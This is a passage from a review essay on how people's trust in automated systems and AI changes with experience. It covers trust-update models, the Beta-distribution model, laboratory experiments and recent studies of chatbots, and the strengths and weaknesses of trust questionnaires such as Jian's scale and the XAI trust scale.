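Another approach leaves more of the task to the machine. *Dave…I can assure you …that it's going to be all right …* (2017) surveys "assurances," the ways an artificial agent can affect a user's trust. A program might display a confidence level with each answer. This would take less of a busy forecaster's time than running tests, but the user then depends on the machine to detect its own failures. After the update, the pharmacist's program could have displayed high confidence in a liquid dose that was ten times too large.

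### From actual to perceived trustworthiness

Users can't observe a system's trustworthiness directly, so they have to infer it, whether they run their own tests or read a confidence display. In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, a 2025 conceptual paper, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues set out the steps of this inference in their trustworthiness assessment model. They distinguish a system's actual trustworthiness from its perceived trustworthiness, which is what a person concludes about it.

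The model adapts psychological theories of how people judge personality. People can't see directly that a stranger is extraverted, so they infer it from cues such as talkativeness and brightly colored clothes. They judge an AI system the same way, using cues such as its reported accuracy, its explanations or the logo of the company that made it.

An accurate judgment requires cues that are relevant and available, and a person who detects them and uses them correctly. For the pharmacist's patients with kidney disease, the date of the laboratory result is a relevant cue, because the program gets their doses right only when the result is from the same day. If the program doesn't display the date, the cue is unavailable to her. If it displays the date in small gray print, she may not notice it. And if she sees the date but doesn't know that a day's delay matters, she will not use it correctly.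 Designers can fix the first two problems by changing the screen, but the third calls for training or an explanation.

The model also covers cues that come from other people, which Schlicker and colleagues call secondary cues. Developers test a system and publish some of the results, a certification body may add a label, and managers and colleagues pass on their opinions. These cues save time, but the people who provide them may leave something out or want something different from the system than the user does. The pharmacist's swift trust in her first week was based on secondary cues from the hospital and her supervisor.

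In this model, a system's actual trustworthiness depends partly on what people want from it. Suppose two patients, one with light skin and one with dark skin, both want an AI system that recognizes skin cancer with at least 90 percent accuracy. If the system is 95 percent accurate on light skin and 80 percent accurate on dark skin, it meets only the first patient's standard. An average accuracy for all patients would mislead at least one of them.

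Under this definition, a system's actual trustworthiness increases if a user lowers her standards, even though nothing about the system has changed. Schlicker and colleagues accept this odd consequence. It is reasonable if she had expected near perfection, but less so if she has become used to a bad system, because she would then seem to have judged it correctly when she had only come to expect less of it. It is clearer to describe how well the system performs in given conditions separately from what each user needs.

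Active exploration fits the assessment model well, since a user who probes a machine produces new cues. But it can also mislead, because some of the research that Schlicker and colleagues review suggests that a few personal experiences with a system influence laypeople's judgment more than the results of large-scale testing do. If the pharmacist's manual reports that the program misses 5 percent of dangerous combinations, her ten successful trials should hardly change her opinion, but they may well convince her that the manual is too pessimistic. An interface for active exploration would need to show users how little a short run of successes proves, perhaps by displaying their own results next to the developers' test results.

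Schlicker and colleagues point out that a user who knows a system is wrong 5 percent of the time must still judge whether the current recommendation is one of the wrong ones. The user can't judge this from a certificate or an accuracy figure, and needs cues about the case itself, such as a satellite image that doesn't match the radar or a laboratory result from the day before.

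## How does trust change with experience in experiments?

Laboratory experiments, unlike the interviews with forecasters, can follow trust as it changes. Researchers have people work with the same machine many times and ask them after each run how much they trust it.

### Faults in a simulated plant

John Lee and Neville Moray published the best-known early experiment of this kind in 1992. Their participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or automatically. They completed 60 runs over three days, including ten for training, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) report that trust rose gently while the pumps worked and dropped sharply after runs 26 and 40, in which a pump failed to respond correctly.

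In the model Lee and Moray fitted to these ratings, trust after a run depends on how well the plant performed, whether a fault occurred, and trust after the previous run. Recovery is slow because a person who has just lost trust starts the next run from the lower level, even if the pump works perfectly again. Suppose a fault lowers someone's trust by three points, and 80 percent of the loss carries over from each run to the next. Her trust is still 2.4 points below its earlier level after one good run, and about one point below it after five.

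In a second study, from 1994, Lee and Moray also asked operators how confident they were in their own manual control. Operators generally used the automatic controllers when their trust in them exceeded their self-confidence, and used manual control when it didn't.

Muir and Moray's two 1996 experiments used a similar simulated plant. Trust fell at any sign of incompetence in the automation, even one that had no effect on the plant's output. Distrust of one function spread to other functions of the same component, but not to a separate component. When operators trusted the automation more, they used it more and watched it less. Apart from a few exceptions, their trust changed little with experience.

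Yang and colleagues describe a later experiment, from 2012, in which Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch gave people about 20 good experiences with an automated aid and one or two bad ones. Trust again fell sharply after the failures. But failures this rare are also surprising, so people may be reacting to the surprise as much as to the failure.

### Rating trust after every trial

Yang and colleagues therefore gave 75 people a computer aid that failed often. Each person looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each and then spent four minutes writing down facts about four famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. In each of 40 trials, the person then saw one of the pictures next to a new one and chose the one they remembered. The aid recommended the left or the right picture. The person made a final choice, learned whether it was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0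 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group.

Wrong recommendations changed trust more than correct ones did, and the size of the change also depended on the person's own performance. Trust in the aid fell more after a wrong recommendation if the person's final answer was also wrong. It rose more after a correct recommendation if the person's own first choice had been wrong. Trust may also have fallen more after a wrong recommendation if the first choice had been right, but this difference was only marginally significant.

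Yang and colleagues treat these effects as biases, since the aid is equally accurate either way. "Bias" seems too harsh a word for the extra credit people gave the aid when it corrected them. To decide whether to consult an aid, a person needs to know how often it is right when she is wrong. An aid that recognizes only the pictures she already remembers doesn't help her, however accurate it is.

Part of the difference between how much failures lower trust and how much successes raise it is also unavoidable. If trust settles at a steady level, its gains and losses have to cancel out. With an aid that is right on 80 trials out of 100, 80 gains must offset 20 losses, so the average loss must be four times the average gain, even for someone who judges the aid perfectly fairly. To find out whether people give failures extra weight, researchers need a model that separates the weight of an experience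 from the current level of trust.

### Trust as the mean of a Beta distribution

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed such a model. It represents trust by a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, here called a and b. The predicted level of trust, T, is the mean of the distribution:

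T = a/(a + b).

Each time the machine succeeds, a fixed weight is added to a, and each time it fails, another fixed weight is added to b. The starting values of a and b describe the person's attitude before any experience with the machine.

Suppose someone starts with a = b = 5 and gives each success a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 3.

| Experience | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
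| Ten successes | 15 | 5 | 0.75 |
| One failure | 15 | 8 | 0.65 |
| Nine more successes | 24 | 8 | 0.75 |

She needs nine successes to regain the trust she loses after one failure. In general, the number of successes needed to make up for a failure is the failure weight divided by the success weight, times a/b. Here that is 3 × 15/5 = 9.

For a more experienced user, who has seen 100 successes instead of ten, trust is 0.95, and the same failure lowers it only to 0.93. But full recovery takes longer. Because a/b is now 21, the user needs 63 more successes.

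Even if she had given successes and failures equal weight, a failure at a trust level of 0.75 would have lowered her trust about three times as much as a success would have raised it, so that much of the difference is unavoidable. Guo and Yang found that most people also gave failures more weight, which is better evidence of an extra penalty for failure than a comparison of gains and losses in trust.

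Guo and Yang's data came from 39 people who controlled four simulated drones while looking for threats in the pictures the drones sent back. An automatic detector, set to be right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, helped them. Each person completed 100 trials in about an hour and rated their trust after every one. Guo and Yang fitted the model to a person's first ten ratings, using the other participants' data as a guide, and then corrected it with one new rating every ten trials. The model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for a third model.

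The comparison somewhat favors Guo and Yang's model, because they restricted the other two models to the detector's successes and failures, leaving out the user's behavior. Their model's accuracy also depends on regular new ratings, and its error rose to 0.085 when it received one only every 25 trials. Still, it has an advantage because it allows a failure to matter less as experience accumulates, while in the other two models a failure has the same effect however much experience the user has.

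The model also predicts where trust will settle. If the machine succeeds with a constant probability r, and the success and failure weights are w and v, trust approaches

rw/(rw + (1 − r)v).

With weights of 1 and 3 and a machine that is right 80 percent of the time, this is 0.57. With equal weights it would be 0.80.

### When a user stops relying on the machine

Hoffman and colleagues describe a threshold effect, in which people's trust in a machine rises or falls without changing how much they rely on it, until their reliance changes abruptly.

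Suppose the user in the example relies on the machine only when her trust exceeds her self-confidence of 0.70, much as Lee and Moray's operators did. Her first ten runs must have been compulsory training, because with an initial trust of 0.50 she would never have chosen to use the machine. After training, her trust is 0.75, so she keeps using the machine. The failure lowers her trust to 0.65, and she goes back to doing the work by hand.

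If she can still see how the machine would have done, four successes will bring her trust back above 0.70, and she will start using it again. But if she can see how the machine performs only by using it, as with a pump controller, she gets no new evidence. Then a and b stay at 15 and 8, and her trust stays at 0.65, however good the machine is.

The timing of the failure can therefore decide whether she uses the machine at all. If she had seen 14 successes first instead of ten, the failure would have left her trust just above 0.70 and she would have carried on. Suppose a large group of people with her weights and self-confidence finish training with ten successes on a machine that is right 95 percent of the time. About 19 percent of them will see a failure in the next four runs and give the machine up for good. The rest will have more experience when their first failure comes, so they will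 keep using the machine. Unlike the two operators in the example of Lee and See's feedback loop, these people all start with the same trust and differ only in when, by chance, their first failure happens.

She can get out of this trap if a supervisor tells her to use the machine, if she watches a colleague use it, or if she loses confidence in her own work. A practice mode like the one imagined for the pharmacist's program would also help.

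The experiment with pictures could not reveal such a trap. Participants had only two pictures to choose from, so once they learned whether their final answer was correct, they could work out whether the aid had been right, even if they had ignored it. Guo and Yang's model likewise assumes that people can see how the machine performed as soon as each task ends. It predicts trust while evidence keeps arriving, but needs a separate rule for reliance to describe what happens when the evidence stops.

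### Differences between people

Guo and Yang sorted their 39 participants into three groups. "Bayesian decision makers" adjusted their trust in response to the detector's performance, and their trust settled over time, as the model predicts. "Oscillators" gave ratings that swung widely, and "disbelievers" reported constantly low trust. Four people almost always gave very low ratings.

Guo and Yang sorted people using two measures, one of which was how badly their model predicted each person's ratings. An oscillator is therefore, more or less by definition, someone whose ratings the model predicts poorly. Such a person might be inconsistent, but might also be responding to something the model leaves out.

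Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found the same three groups among 130 people who worked with a less accurate detector, which was right 62 to 70 percent of the time. In each of 100 ten-second trials, participants used a joystick to hold a drifting circle on a crosshair and reported whether a person appeared in any of four photographs. They could see either the circle or the photographs, but not both at once. At the start of each trial, the detector signaled "Danger" or "Clear", and participants could accept the signal or switch to the photographs to check it. After each trial, they learned whether the detector had been right and rated their trust in it.

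A survey before the experiment had measured 28 personal characteristics, and the groups differed on seven of them. Disbelievers tended to score high on neuroticism and to expect the technology to perform less well. They were also the least likely to follow the detector without checking. Oscillators tended to be more extraverted and to report more positive moods. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, 28 comparisons would produce one or two differences by chance, so some of the seven may not appear in another sample. A decision tree that used these characteristics assigned 70 percent of people to the right group. Always guessing the largest group would be right for everyone in that group, so the tree's accuracy is impressive only if that group made up much less than 70 percent of the sample.

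Other researchers whom Chung and Yang review found two groups instead of three, such as "followers" and "preservers" of a robot's recommendations, or "confident" and "skeptical" users of an automated vehicle. The clustering method behind the three types divides people into however many groups the researcher chooses, even when the differences between people are gradual. The types are a convenient way to describe how much people vary, but it would be unwise to treat them as fixed kinds of person.

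### Where one number is not enough

Even Guo and Yang's model keeps track of two numbers, a and b. A trust level of 0.75 could come from a = 15 and b = 5, or from a = 150 and b = 50. In the example, one failure would lower the first to 0.65 and the second only to 0.74. In this model, the pair of a and b is a state in the technical sense, but the rating alone is not, because knowing the person's history would improve on its prediction of what they do next. The pair still describes a single attitude, with a level and a degree of firmness, so this much dependence on history is not evidence for several kinds of trust.

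In Chung and Yang's experiment, the less reliable detector deserved more trust than the more reliable one when it signaled "Clear". In the group with 62 percent reliability, 54 of the 56 "Clear" signals were correct (96 percent), compared with 75 percent of "Clear" signals in the group with 70 percent reliability. "Danger" signals were correct only 8 times out of 44 (18 percent) in the first group and 67 percent of the time in the second.

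A participant in the first group had good reason to accept every "Clear" and to check every "Danger", but had only one scale on which to rate the detector. Someone with a steady opinion of each signal might well have moved the rating up and down depending on which signal had just appeared, and would then look like an oscillator on the graph. Two copies of the Beta model, one for each signal, could describe such a user. Hoffman and colleagues would call this circumscribed trust, meaning trust limited to one function of the machine.

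### Studies of AI from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have less control over experience with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because people bring their own questions and often never learn whether an answer was right. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys of students and staff at one German university campus over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 respondents. The share of respondents who used AI daily rose from 52 percent to 96 percent.

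On an eight-point scale, the average rating of AI's reliability rose from 4.1 to 4.9, while the rating of how safe data are with it fell from 5.9 to 4.9. The first rating is about the quality of the answers and the second is about what happens to the user's data, and asking for the two ratings separately is enough to distinguish them. A researcher who averaged them into one trust score would have seen it move only from 5.0 to 4.9 and concluded that little had changed.

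People also relied on AI more as they became less confident in their ability to check solutions. The share who used AI for difficult problems rose from 52 to 74 percent, while the share who felt able to check a solution to such a problem fell from 86 to 68 percent. If these users count every answer that looks right as a success, their trust will rise whether or not the answers are correct.

The surveys do not show that any one person's trust changed, because people joined and left between them. There were so few respondents that a handful of newcomers could shift the averages, and there was no comparison group. The results are more useful as a reason to measure several kinds of trust than as evidence of how trust in language models develops.

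Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, simulated a case in which a person and a machine share the work. The 157 participants played students planning their courses with a human advisor. For about half of them, the advisor overlooked an invalid course. Depending on the group, the advisor then found the error in a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check the plan, or received an automatic warning from the assistant. Every student ended up with a correct schedule.

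People trusted the advisor less after the advisor overlooked a course, even when the AI assistant caught the error. Without AI, the advisor's average trust rating was 64 out of 100 after an error and 85 when there had been none. When the advisor called on the assistant, the averages were 67 and 83. Kim and colleagues had expected the assistant's involvement to reduce the loss of trust in the advisor, but found no reliable effect, though they may have missed a small one. People who had seen the assistant catch an error also did not trust it significantly more than people who had seen no error.

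The Beta model would predict no gain in trust for the assistant, since it had made no mistake in either case and a success counts the same whatever the human did. The experiment with pictures suggests otherwise, because its participants gave the aid more credit for being right when they themselves had been wrong. But those participants had also seen the aid fail on other trials, so they could learn something from each correction, whereas the assistant in the advising study was always right. People in the advising study met the assistant once and rated it once afterward, so the study compares groups of people and can't show how anyone's trust changed.

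To describe even these results, a model needs separate levels of trust for the advisor, the assistant and the two as a team, and a rule for dividing credit and blame among them. The Beta model has no such rule because it covers trust in only one machine.

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports an online survey in which 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, gave written answers to questions about hallucinations, which are false but plausible answers from language models. Among the 187 who used language models, 49 percent said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20 percent reported a small loss and 31 percent a large one.

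The 49 percent don't necessarily contradict the laboratory finding that trust falls after failures. About a third of the users had never noticed a hallucination or weren't sure whether they had. Others had been skeptical from the start, so a false answer was little surprise to them. A user with a long record of mixed results, such as a = 150 and b = 50, would hardly notice a drop of 0.01. The survey also relied on people's memory of how their trust had changed, which is a weaker measure than ratings made at the time.

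About 11 percent said that they adjust their trust to the situation. One wrote: "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%". The same person reported 70 to 80 percent trust for answers that had to be correct. This sounds like the contingent trust that Hoffman and colleagues describe, but a single estimate of the chatbot's accuracy could also explain it. Suppose a user believes that a chatbot is right 95 percent of the time and needs two minutes to check an answer. If an error in a recipe would waste ten minutes, she can expect to lose half a minute on average by not checking, so she accepts the answer. If an error in a thesis would waste 300 minutes, she can expect to lose 15 minutes, so she checks. Her estimate of the chatbot's accuracy is the same in both cases, but she may say that she trusts it less with the thesis.

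Another response is harder to fit into such a model. After seeing an example of a hallucination in the survey, one participant wrote that every answer AI had ever given them now made them feel insecure. The example made this person doubt the answers they had counted as successes, rather than just adding one failure to the record.

The difference can be large for the invented user. Suppose her ten successes were chatbot answers that she accepted because they sounded right, and she then discovers that another answer was false. If she treats this as one more failure, her trust falls from 0.75 to 0.65. If she decides that she never knew whether the first ten answers were right, she has to remove them from the count, which leaves a = 5 and b = 8 and lowers her trust to 0.38. A colleague who had given the chatbot the same rating the day before, but had checked the same ten answers, would have no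 reason to discard them and would end up with a trust of 0.65.

A modeler could count checked and unchecked answers separately, but would first have to know that the difference mattered to the user. Hoffman's approach has an advantage over any list of ratings here, because researchers using it ask what a person's trust is based on. The survey comment is one person's reaction, so it doesn't establish that people revise their past experience in this way. The test proposed earlier for pairs of pharmacists could also be used to compare people who had checked a chatbot's earlier answers with people who had not.

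## What does a single trust questionnaire miss?

In the experiments on changing trust, people rated the machine after every run or trial, but most researchers measure trust only once, with a questionnaire after the task. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 89 percent of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires, and that only 6 percent of papers on human-AI interaction measure and report distrust.

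### How a trust scale works

Nobody can observe an attitude directly, so researchers have people rate several statements, called items, about a machine and combine the ratings into a score. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used scale of this kind in 2000. They collected words related to trust and used cluster analysis, a method for grouping similar things, to decide what the scale should cover.

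The scale has 12 items, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable," and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive." To get a single score, researchers first reverse the distrust ratings by subtracting each from 8, and then average all 12 numbers:

score = (sum of the 7 trust ratings + sum of the 5 reversed distrust ratings)/12.

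A user who gives every trust item a 6 and every distrust item a 3 scores (42 + 25)/12, or about 5.6, because each distrust rating of 3 is reversed to a 5. Jian and colleagues combined the two kinds of items because people who gave high trust ratings tended to give low distrust ratings. They concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one dimension. Some later researchers skip the reversal and average the trust and distrust items separately.

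The choice matters for people with mixed opinions. Suppose an experienced pharmacist has good reason both to trust and to distrust her prescription program, and rates all 12 items 6. A new colleague has little reason for either and rates them all 2. Their single scores are 4.3 and 3.7, both close to the middle of the scale. Separate trust and distrust scores would show that the pharmacist is high on both and her colleague is low on both.

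### A rating at the end of the task

Hoffman and colleagues review Jian's scale and several others in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, a 2018 report from a US military research program on AI systems that give users reasons for their outputs. They object that all the scales treat trust as "a static quality or target state" and that researchers measure it only after participants have completed their tasks. They recommend measuring trust repeatedly, with a few items after individual AI recommendations or explanations, and the full scale partway through and at the end. They also want measures that can detect mistrust when it emerges.

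This objection is more to how researchers use the scales than to the items, which people can answer repeatedly. Lee and Moray had already used repeated measurement. An invented example of two lawyers can illustrate why the objection applies to the usual practice.

Maya and Tom use the same AI assistant to summarize contracts and to search for earlier court cases. Each week they rate their overall trust in it from 1 to 5, and after the fourth week they also rate their trust in it for each task.

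| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Summaries | Case searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Tom | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2 | 5 |

Maya was suspicious at first, but she checked dozens of summaries and found them accurate. She also caught the assistant inventing two court cases, so she looks up every case it finds. Tom was enthusiastic until a summary left out an important clause. He has never checked a case search.

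A researcher who saw only the final score of 3.5 would treat Maya and Tom as the same kind of user. If the assistant invents another case the following week, Maya will probably catch it, while Tom may cite it in court.

Repeating the questionnaire wouldn't have revealed this danger. Weekly ratings of overall trust show Maya's trust rising and Tom's falling, but not which tasks they trust the assistant with. A single questionnaire with separate items for the two tasks would have shown that. Hoffman and colleagues themselves argue that people trust a machine for some tasks and mistrust it for others, which is a reason to ask more specific questions as well as to ask more often.

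Specific questions may even matter more. In Guo and Yang's model of trust, the order of successes and failures doesn't matter once all of them have been counted. If Maya and Tom had the same totals for a task, the model predicts that they would react identically to the next error, even if Maya's trust had fallen to its current level and Tom's had risen to it.

### The XAI trust scale

Hoffman and colleagues also recommend a scale of their own. People rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree that:

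- they are confident in the tool and feel it works well;
- its outputs are very predictable;
- it is very reliable, and they can count on it always being correct;
- they feel safe relying on it for the right answers;
- it works very quickly;
- they are wary of it;
- it does the task better than a human novice could;
- they like using it to make decisions.

Most of the items come from a 2009 scale that Cahour and Forzy developed in a study of people learning to use cruise control. The wariness item comes from Jian's scale and is the only one whose score researchers have to reverse before averaging.

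All eight items are about the tool in general, so Maya and Tom could still get the same score. The highest possible score also requires agreeing that the program is always correct. A user who knows that it is right 95 percent of the time should disagree with that item, so anyone who gets the highest score trusts the program too much, unless it never makes a mistake.

According to *Metrics for Explainable AI*, the trust scale is meant for people with considerable experience of the system, not for use right after a first explanation. But it can still be given only once, since nothing in its design requires a second use. Hoffman and colleagues argued that it must be reliable because its items resemble those of earlier scales that had tested well. This is weak evidence, because items can behave differently when they are reworded or recombined. They did more to check another scale in the same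 report, which measures satisfaction with explanations, by having 35 practitioners judge whether its items were necessary.

They later published a journal version of the report, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), which moves the call for repeated measurement from the section on trust to the discussion of limitations near the end. The criticism there is broader, covering all existing trust scales, "including the one presented here." But the advice is more tentative. They recommended repeating the measurement in 2018, but in 2023 they write that it "might be a repeat measure." They also note that frequent questionnaires burden participants, and they leave open how often to give them.

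Hoffman and colleagues have therefore conceded that their scale doesn't measure trusting as they understand it. They can still recommend it consistently, since repeated measurements can record a process. But recommending it fits less well with their objection, in the same article, to the idea of calibrating trust. They say this idea wrongly assumes a single state that moves toward one ideal value, yet their scale also reduces trust to a single value, the average of eight general items. Their theory requires a way to measure several relations at once. They have not yet provided one, though they urge researchers to combine the scale with other measures.

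*Measures for explainable AI* also mentions findings that people may need fewer than ten trials to form a reasonable understanding of an AI system and start to trust it. If so, the timing of repeated measurements matters as much as their number. A researcher who takes the first rating after 20 trials will miss much of the change.

### Testing the scales

Scharowski and colleagues tested Jian's scale and the XAI trust scale with 1,485 US residents. Each person watched two videos, one of an automated car and one of a chatbot. One system worked well and the other failed badly. The failing chatbot, for example, claimed that the sky was brown, and the failing car approached a crosswalk without seeming to slow down for a pedestrian. People filled in both scales after each video.

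Both scales easily distinguished good systems from bad ones. On the XAI trust scale, the chatbot averaged 3.55 when it worked well and 1.73 when it failed. This was an easy test, since almost any sensible question would separate a working chatbot from one that gets the color of the sky wrong. The XAI trust scale is also meant for people with considerable experience of a system, but the participants had only watched the systems, in a study that took about 11 minutes.

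The more demanding test was a factor analysis, which examines whether one underlying quantity or several can explain how people's answers vary together. Scharowski and colleagues judged the fit partly by two statistics, RMSEA and CFI. RMSEA measures how far a proposed structure is from the data and should be below 0.06. CFI compares the structure with one in which the items are unrelated and should be at least 0.95.

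| Scale and structure | RMSEA | CFI |
|---|---|---|
| Jian, one factor | 0.157 | 0.887 |
| Jian, separate trust and distrust factors, two items removed | 0.110 | 0.961 |
| XAI trust scale, one factor | 0.073 | 0.986 |

A single factor fits the XAI trust scale acceptably but Jian's scale poorly. Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise against combining all of Jian's items into the single score that Jian and colleagues originally proposed. Even the two-factor version of Jian's scale fitted well in only one of the four scenarios.

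The two removed items were about familiarity and wariness. Hoffman and colleagues had already objected to asking about familiarity, because researchers know how much experience their participants have. But they had found the wariness item particularly interesting and added it to their own scale. In Jian's scale, that item was about equally related to trust and distrust. People may be wary of a machine because they think it will deceive them, or only because they know it sometimes makes mistakes.

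Trust and distrust correlated at −0.67 in this study, which is strong but still allows some people to be high or low on both. Scharowski and colleagues see the results as further evidence, though not proof, that trust and distrust are separate. But Razin and Feigh warn that negatively worded items can form their own factor just because of their wording. Jian's distrust items are all negatively worded, so this may explain part of the split. The wariness item is some evidence against this explanation, because it is also negatively worded but didn't clearly group with the others.

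The XAI trust scale has a better structure but can't distinguish distrust from a lack of trust. A low score could come from someone who has seen a chatbot fail repeatedly or from someone who doesn't know what it can do.

### Consistency and change

Researchers usually report how consistently people answer the items of a scale, using a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. If a scale has k items and the average correlation between them is r, alpha is approximately

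kr/(1 + (k − 1)r).

The XAI trust scale had an alpha of 0.95, which implies an average correlation of about 0.70 between its eight items. Scharowski and colleagues describe this as good to excellent. But Razin and Feigh say the average correlation should generally be between 0.15 and 0.50, and that an alpha of 0.95 or more suggests redundant items. By that standard, several of the eight items may be nearly the same question.

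Redundant items do reduce random error, which matters when researchers track one person. Suppose chance alone makes someone's answer to any one item vary with a standard deviation of 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Averaging eight items reduces this to 0.8/√8, or 0.28 points. To be 95 percent confident that the person's trust has changed between two occasions, a researcher needs a difference of about 0.8 points on the eight-item average, or 2.2 points on a single item. Maya's rise from 2.0 to 3.5 would count as a change on the eight-item average, but could be chance on a single item. Her weekly steps of half a point would be too small to count on either.

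A researcher can reduce the error of a single item by averaging a participant's ratings from eight trials in a row. This works only if the participant's trust stays the same during those trials, and the average will hide any change.

Many trust questionnaires have had much less testing than these two. Razin and Feigh examined 173 experiments and found that a third used questionnaires developed by the experimenters themselves. About 13 percent used a single question, and about 22 percent used all or part of Jian's scale. Of the 62 distinct questionnaires Razin and Feigh identified, 24 percent had no reported test of reliability or validity, and another 24 percent had only Cronbach's alpha. A high alpha shows that people answer the items consistently, but they would also do so if every item measured how much they like the machine rather than how much they trust it.

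Razin and Feigh also found that overall trust was correlated with belief in the machine's ability (0.47), belief that it follows rules and norms (0.40), and belief that it shares the user's goals (0.37). These are partial correlations, which take other measured factors into account. Questionnaires that cover only performance therefore miss other reasons for trust. They may also miss how firmly people hold these beliefs, which in Guo and Yang's model affects how much one failure lowers trust.

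### Trust scores and behavior

In the same meta-analysis, overall trust had a partial correlation of 0.63 with people's intention to use a machine. This is a fairly strong relationship, though the seven studies behind it varied widely. Part of the correlation may come from asking about both in a questionnaire, since people like to give consistent answers.

In a 2024 review, Patton and Wickens found a low correlation between people's trust in automation and their dependence on it. Researchers therefore can't substitute a trust score for observing whether people follow the machine's advice.

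Trust can strongly affect each person's decision to rely on a machine and still have little correlation with reliance across a group. Suppose two operators choose between automatic and manual control by comparing their trust in the controller with their confidence in themselves, as Lee and Moray's operators did. One rates his trust at 8 out of 10 and his self-confidence at 9, so he works by hand. The other rates her trust at 5 and her self-confidence at 3, so she uses the controller. The operator with more trust relies on the machine less, but if his trust rose to 10, he would switch to automatic control. A questionnaire that also measured self-confidence would predict these operators' behavior much better.

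### Why researchers still use questionnaires

If trust is an attitude, behavior alone can't measure it, and the obvious way to find out what people think is to ask them. Standard questionnaires let researchers compare results across studies, which is hard when each team writes its own items. They are also cheap, and Scharowski and colleagues paid about £1.50 per person, or around £2,250 in total. Interviewing each of their participants for an hour and a half, as Cains and colleagues did with forecasters, would have taken more than 2,200 hours.

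One measurement is enough for some research questions. If researchers randomly assign people to two versions of a program, differences in their earlier trust should roughly balance out, and the final scores can show which version people trust more. But those scores can't show how long the difference took to appear or whether the extra trust is justified.

Repeated ratings take time, interrupt the work, and may disrupt the behavior that researchers want to study. People may also repeat their earlier answers to seem consistent, or start looking for errors because they know another rating is coming. Razin and Feigh point out that asking about deception can make people suspicious. This is a particular concern with Jian's scale, where the first two items are about whether the system is deceptive and underhanded. A participant who reads them after each of 40 trials may become suspicious of the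 system.

Researchers could test whether repeated questions about trust change people's trust by randomly assigning some participants to rate it throughout a task and others to rate it only at the end. If the two groups gave different final ratings or relied on the machine to different degrees, the repeated questions had an effect.

### Combining several records

Each alternative to a one-shot questionnaire would reveal something different about Maya and Tom.

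| Method | What it would reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short repeated ratings | Maya's trust is rising and Tom's is falling | Single items are noisy, and asking may change the answer |
| Ratings by task | Maya trusts the summaries, and Tom trusts the searches | Researchers have to know in advance which tasks matter |
| Behavioral records | Maya looks up every case, and Tom looks up none | Tom may be short of time rather than trusting |
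| Interviews | Maya found two invented cases | Interviews are slow, and people may misremember their reasons |

A questionnaire can have some of the strengths of an interview if it includes a space for comments. Of the scales that *Metrics for Explainable AI* reviews, only the one by Adams and colleagues does this. Researchers could also ask people to predict how the AI will do on particular cases, a method that Hoffman and colleagues recommend for studying how well users understand a system. If Tom predicted that the next ten case searches would all be correct and only eight were, his error would be easy to interpret, unlike a trust score of 3.5.

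In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) combined several of these methods in a testbed built around a chatbot. Fifteen people used it for tasks in hiring, finance or law. At each step, the testbed recorded whether they accepted the chatbot's answer, and they rated the chatbot's reliability and predictability, their own confidence and the importance of the task. They also thought aloud as they worked and filled in questionnaires before and after. The 15 sessions recorded 144 steps in total.

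The testbed used the ratings and decisions to estimate each person's trust on a scale from 0 to 1. For one person working on a legal task, the estimate started at 0.66 and rose to 0.88 by the fourth step. It fell to 0.65 at the sixth step, after a researcher secretly made one of the chatbot's answers worse, and ended at 0.74. Questionnaires before and after the task could have shown a small increase and missed the drop in between.

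In 16 of 25 cases in which the chatbot's performance got worse, the estimate stayed exactly the same. People may not have noticed the decline, or may have noticed it and not cared. The comments Ding and colleagues collected help explain this. Participants often tolerated incomplete answers to open-ended questions but rejected inaccurate answers when there was a clear standard of correctness, and one number for overall trust can't express this difference.

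The estimate also mixes trust with reliance. About 85 percent of its weight comes from decisions to accept or reject an answer, and about 15 percent from ratings. Someone who doubts an answer but accepts it because of a deadline will therefore seem to trust the chatbot. The separate records are more informative because they show that this person accepted the answer but rated it low.

To detect too much or too little trust, the testbed compared this estimate with an estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness. Both range from 0 to 1, but that alone doesn't make them comparable. The trustworthiness estimate started at 0.925, the underlying language model's score on a general knowledge test. The estimates of people's trust started between 0.54 and 0.75, so the testbed classified all 15 people as trusting the chatbot too little before they had used it. However, their average answer to questions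 about their intention to trust was about 5 out of 7, which doesn't suggest unusual suspicion.

Ding and colleagues acknowledge further problems. They had not reversed the questionnaire items about privacy concerns and risk aversion, so people who were more worried started with higher estimated trust. A hidden researcher decided when to introduce and correct flaws, which makes it hard to tell what caused a change. Participants could also see the estimates of their own trust and the chatbot's trustworthiness while they worked, which may have influenced their ratings. For the next version, Ding and colleagues want the testbed to track the evidence behind each estimate instead of relying on the difference between two numbers.

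## What is calibrated reliance, and is it the right goal?

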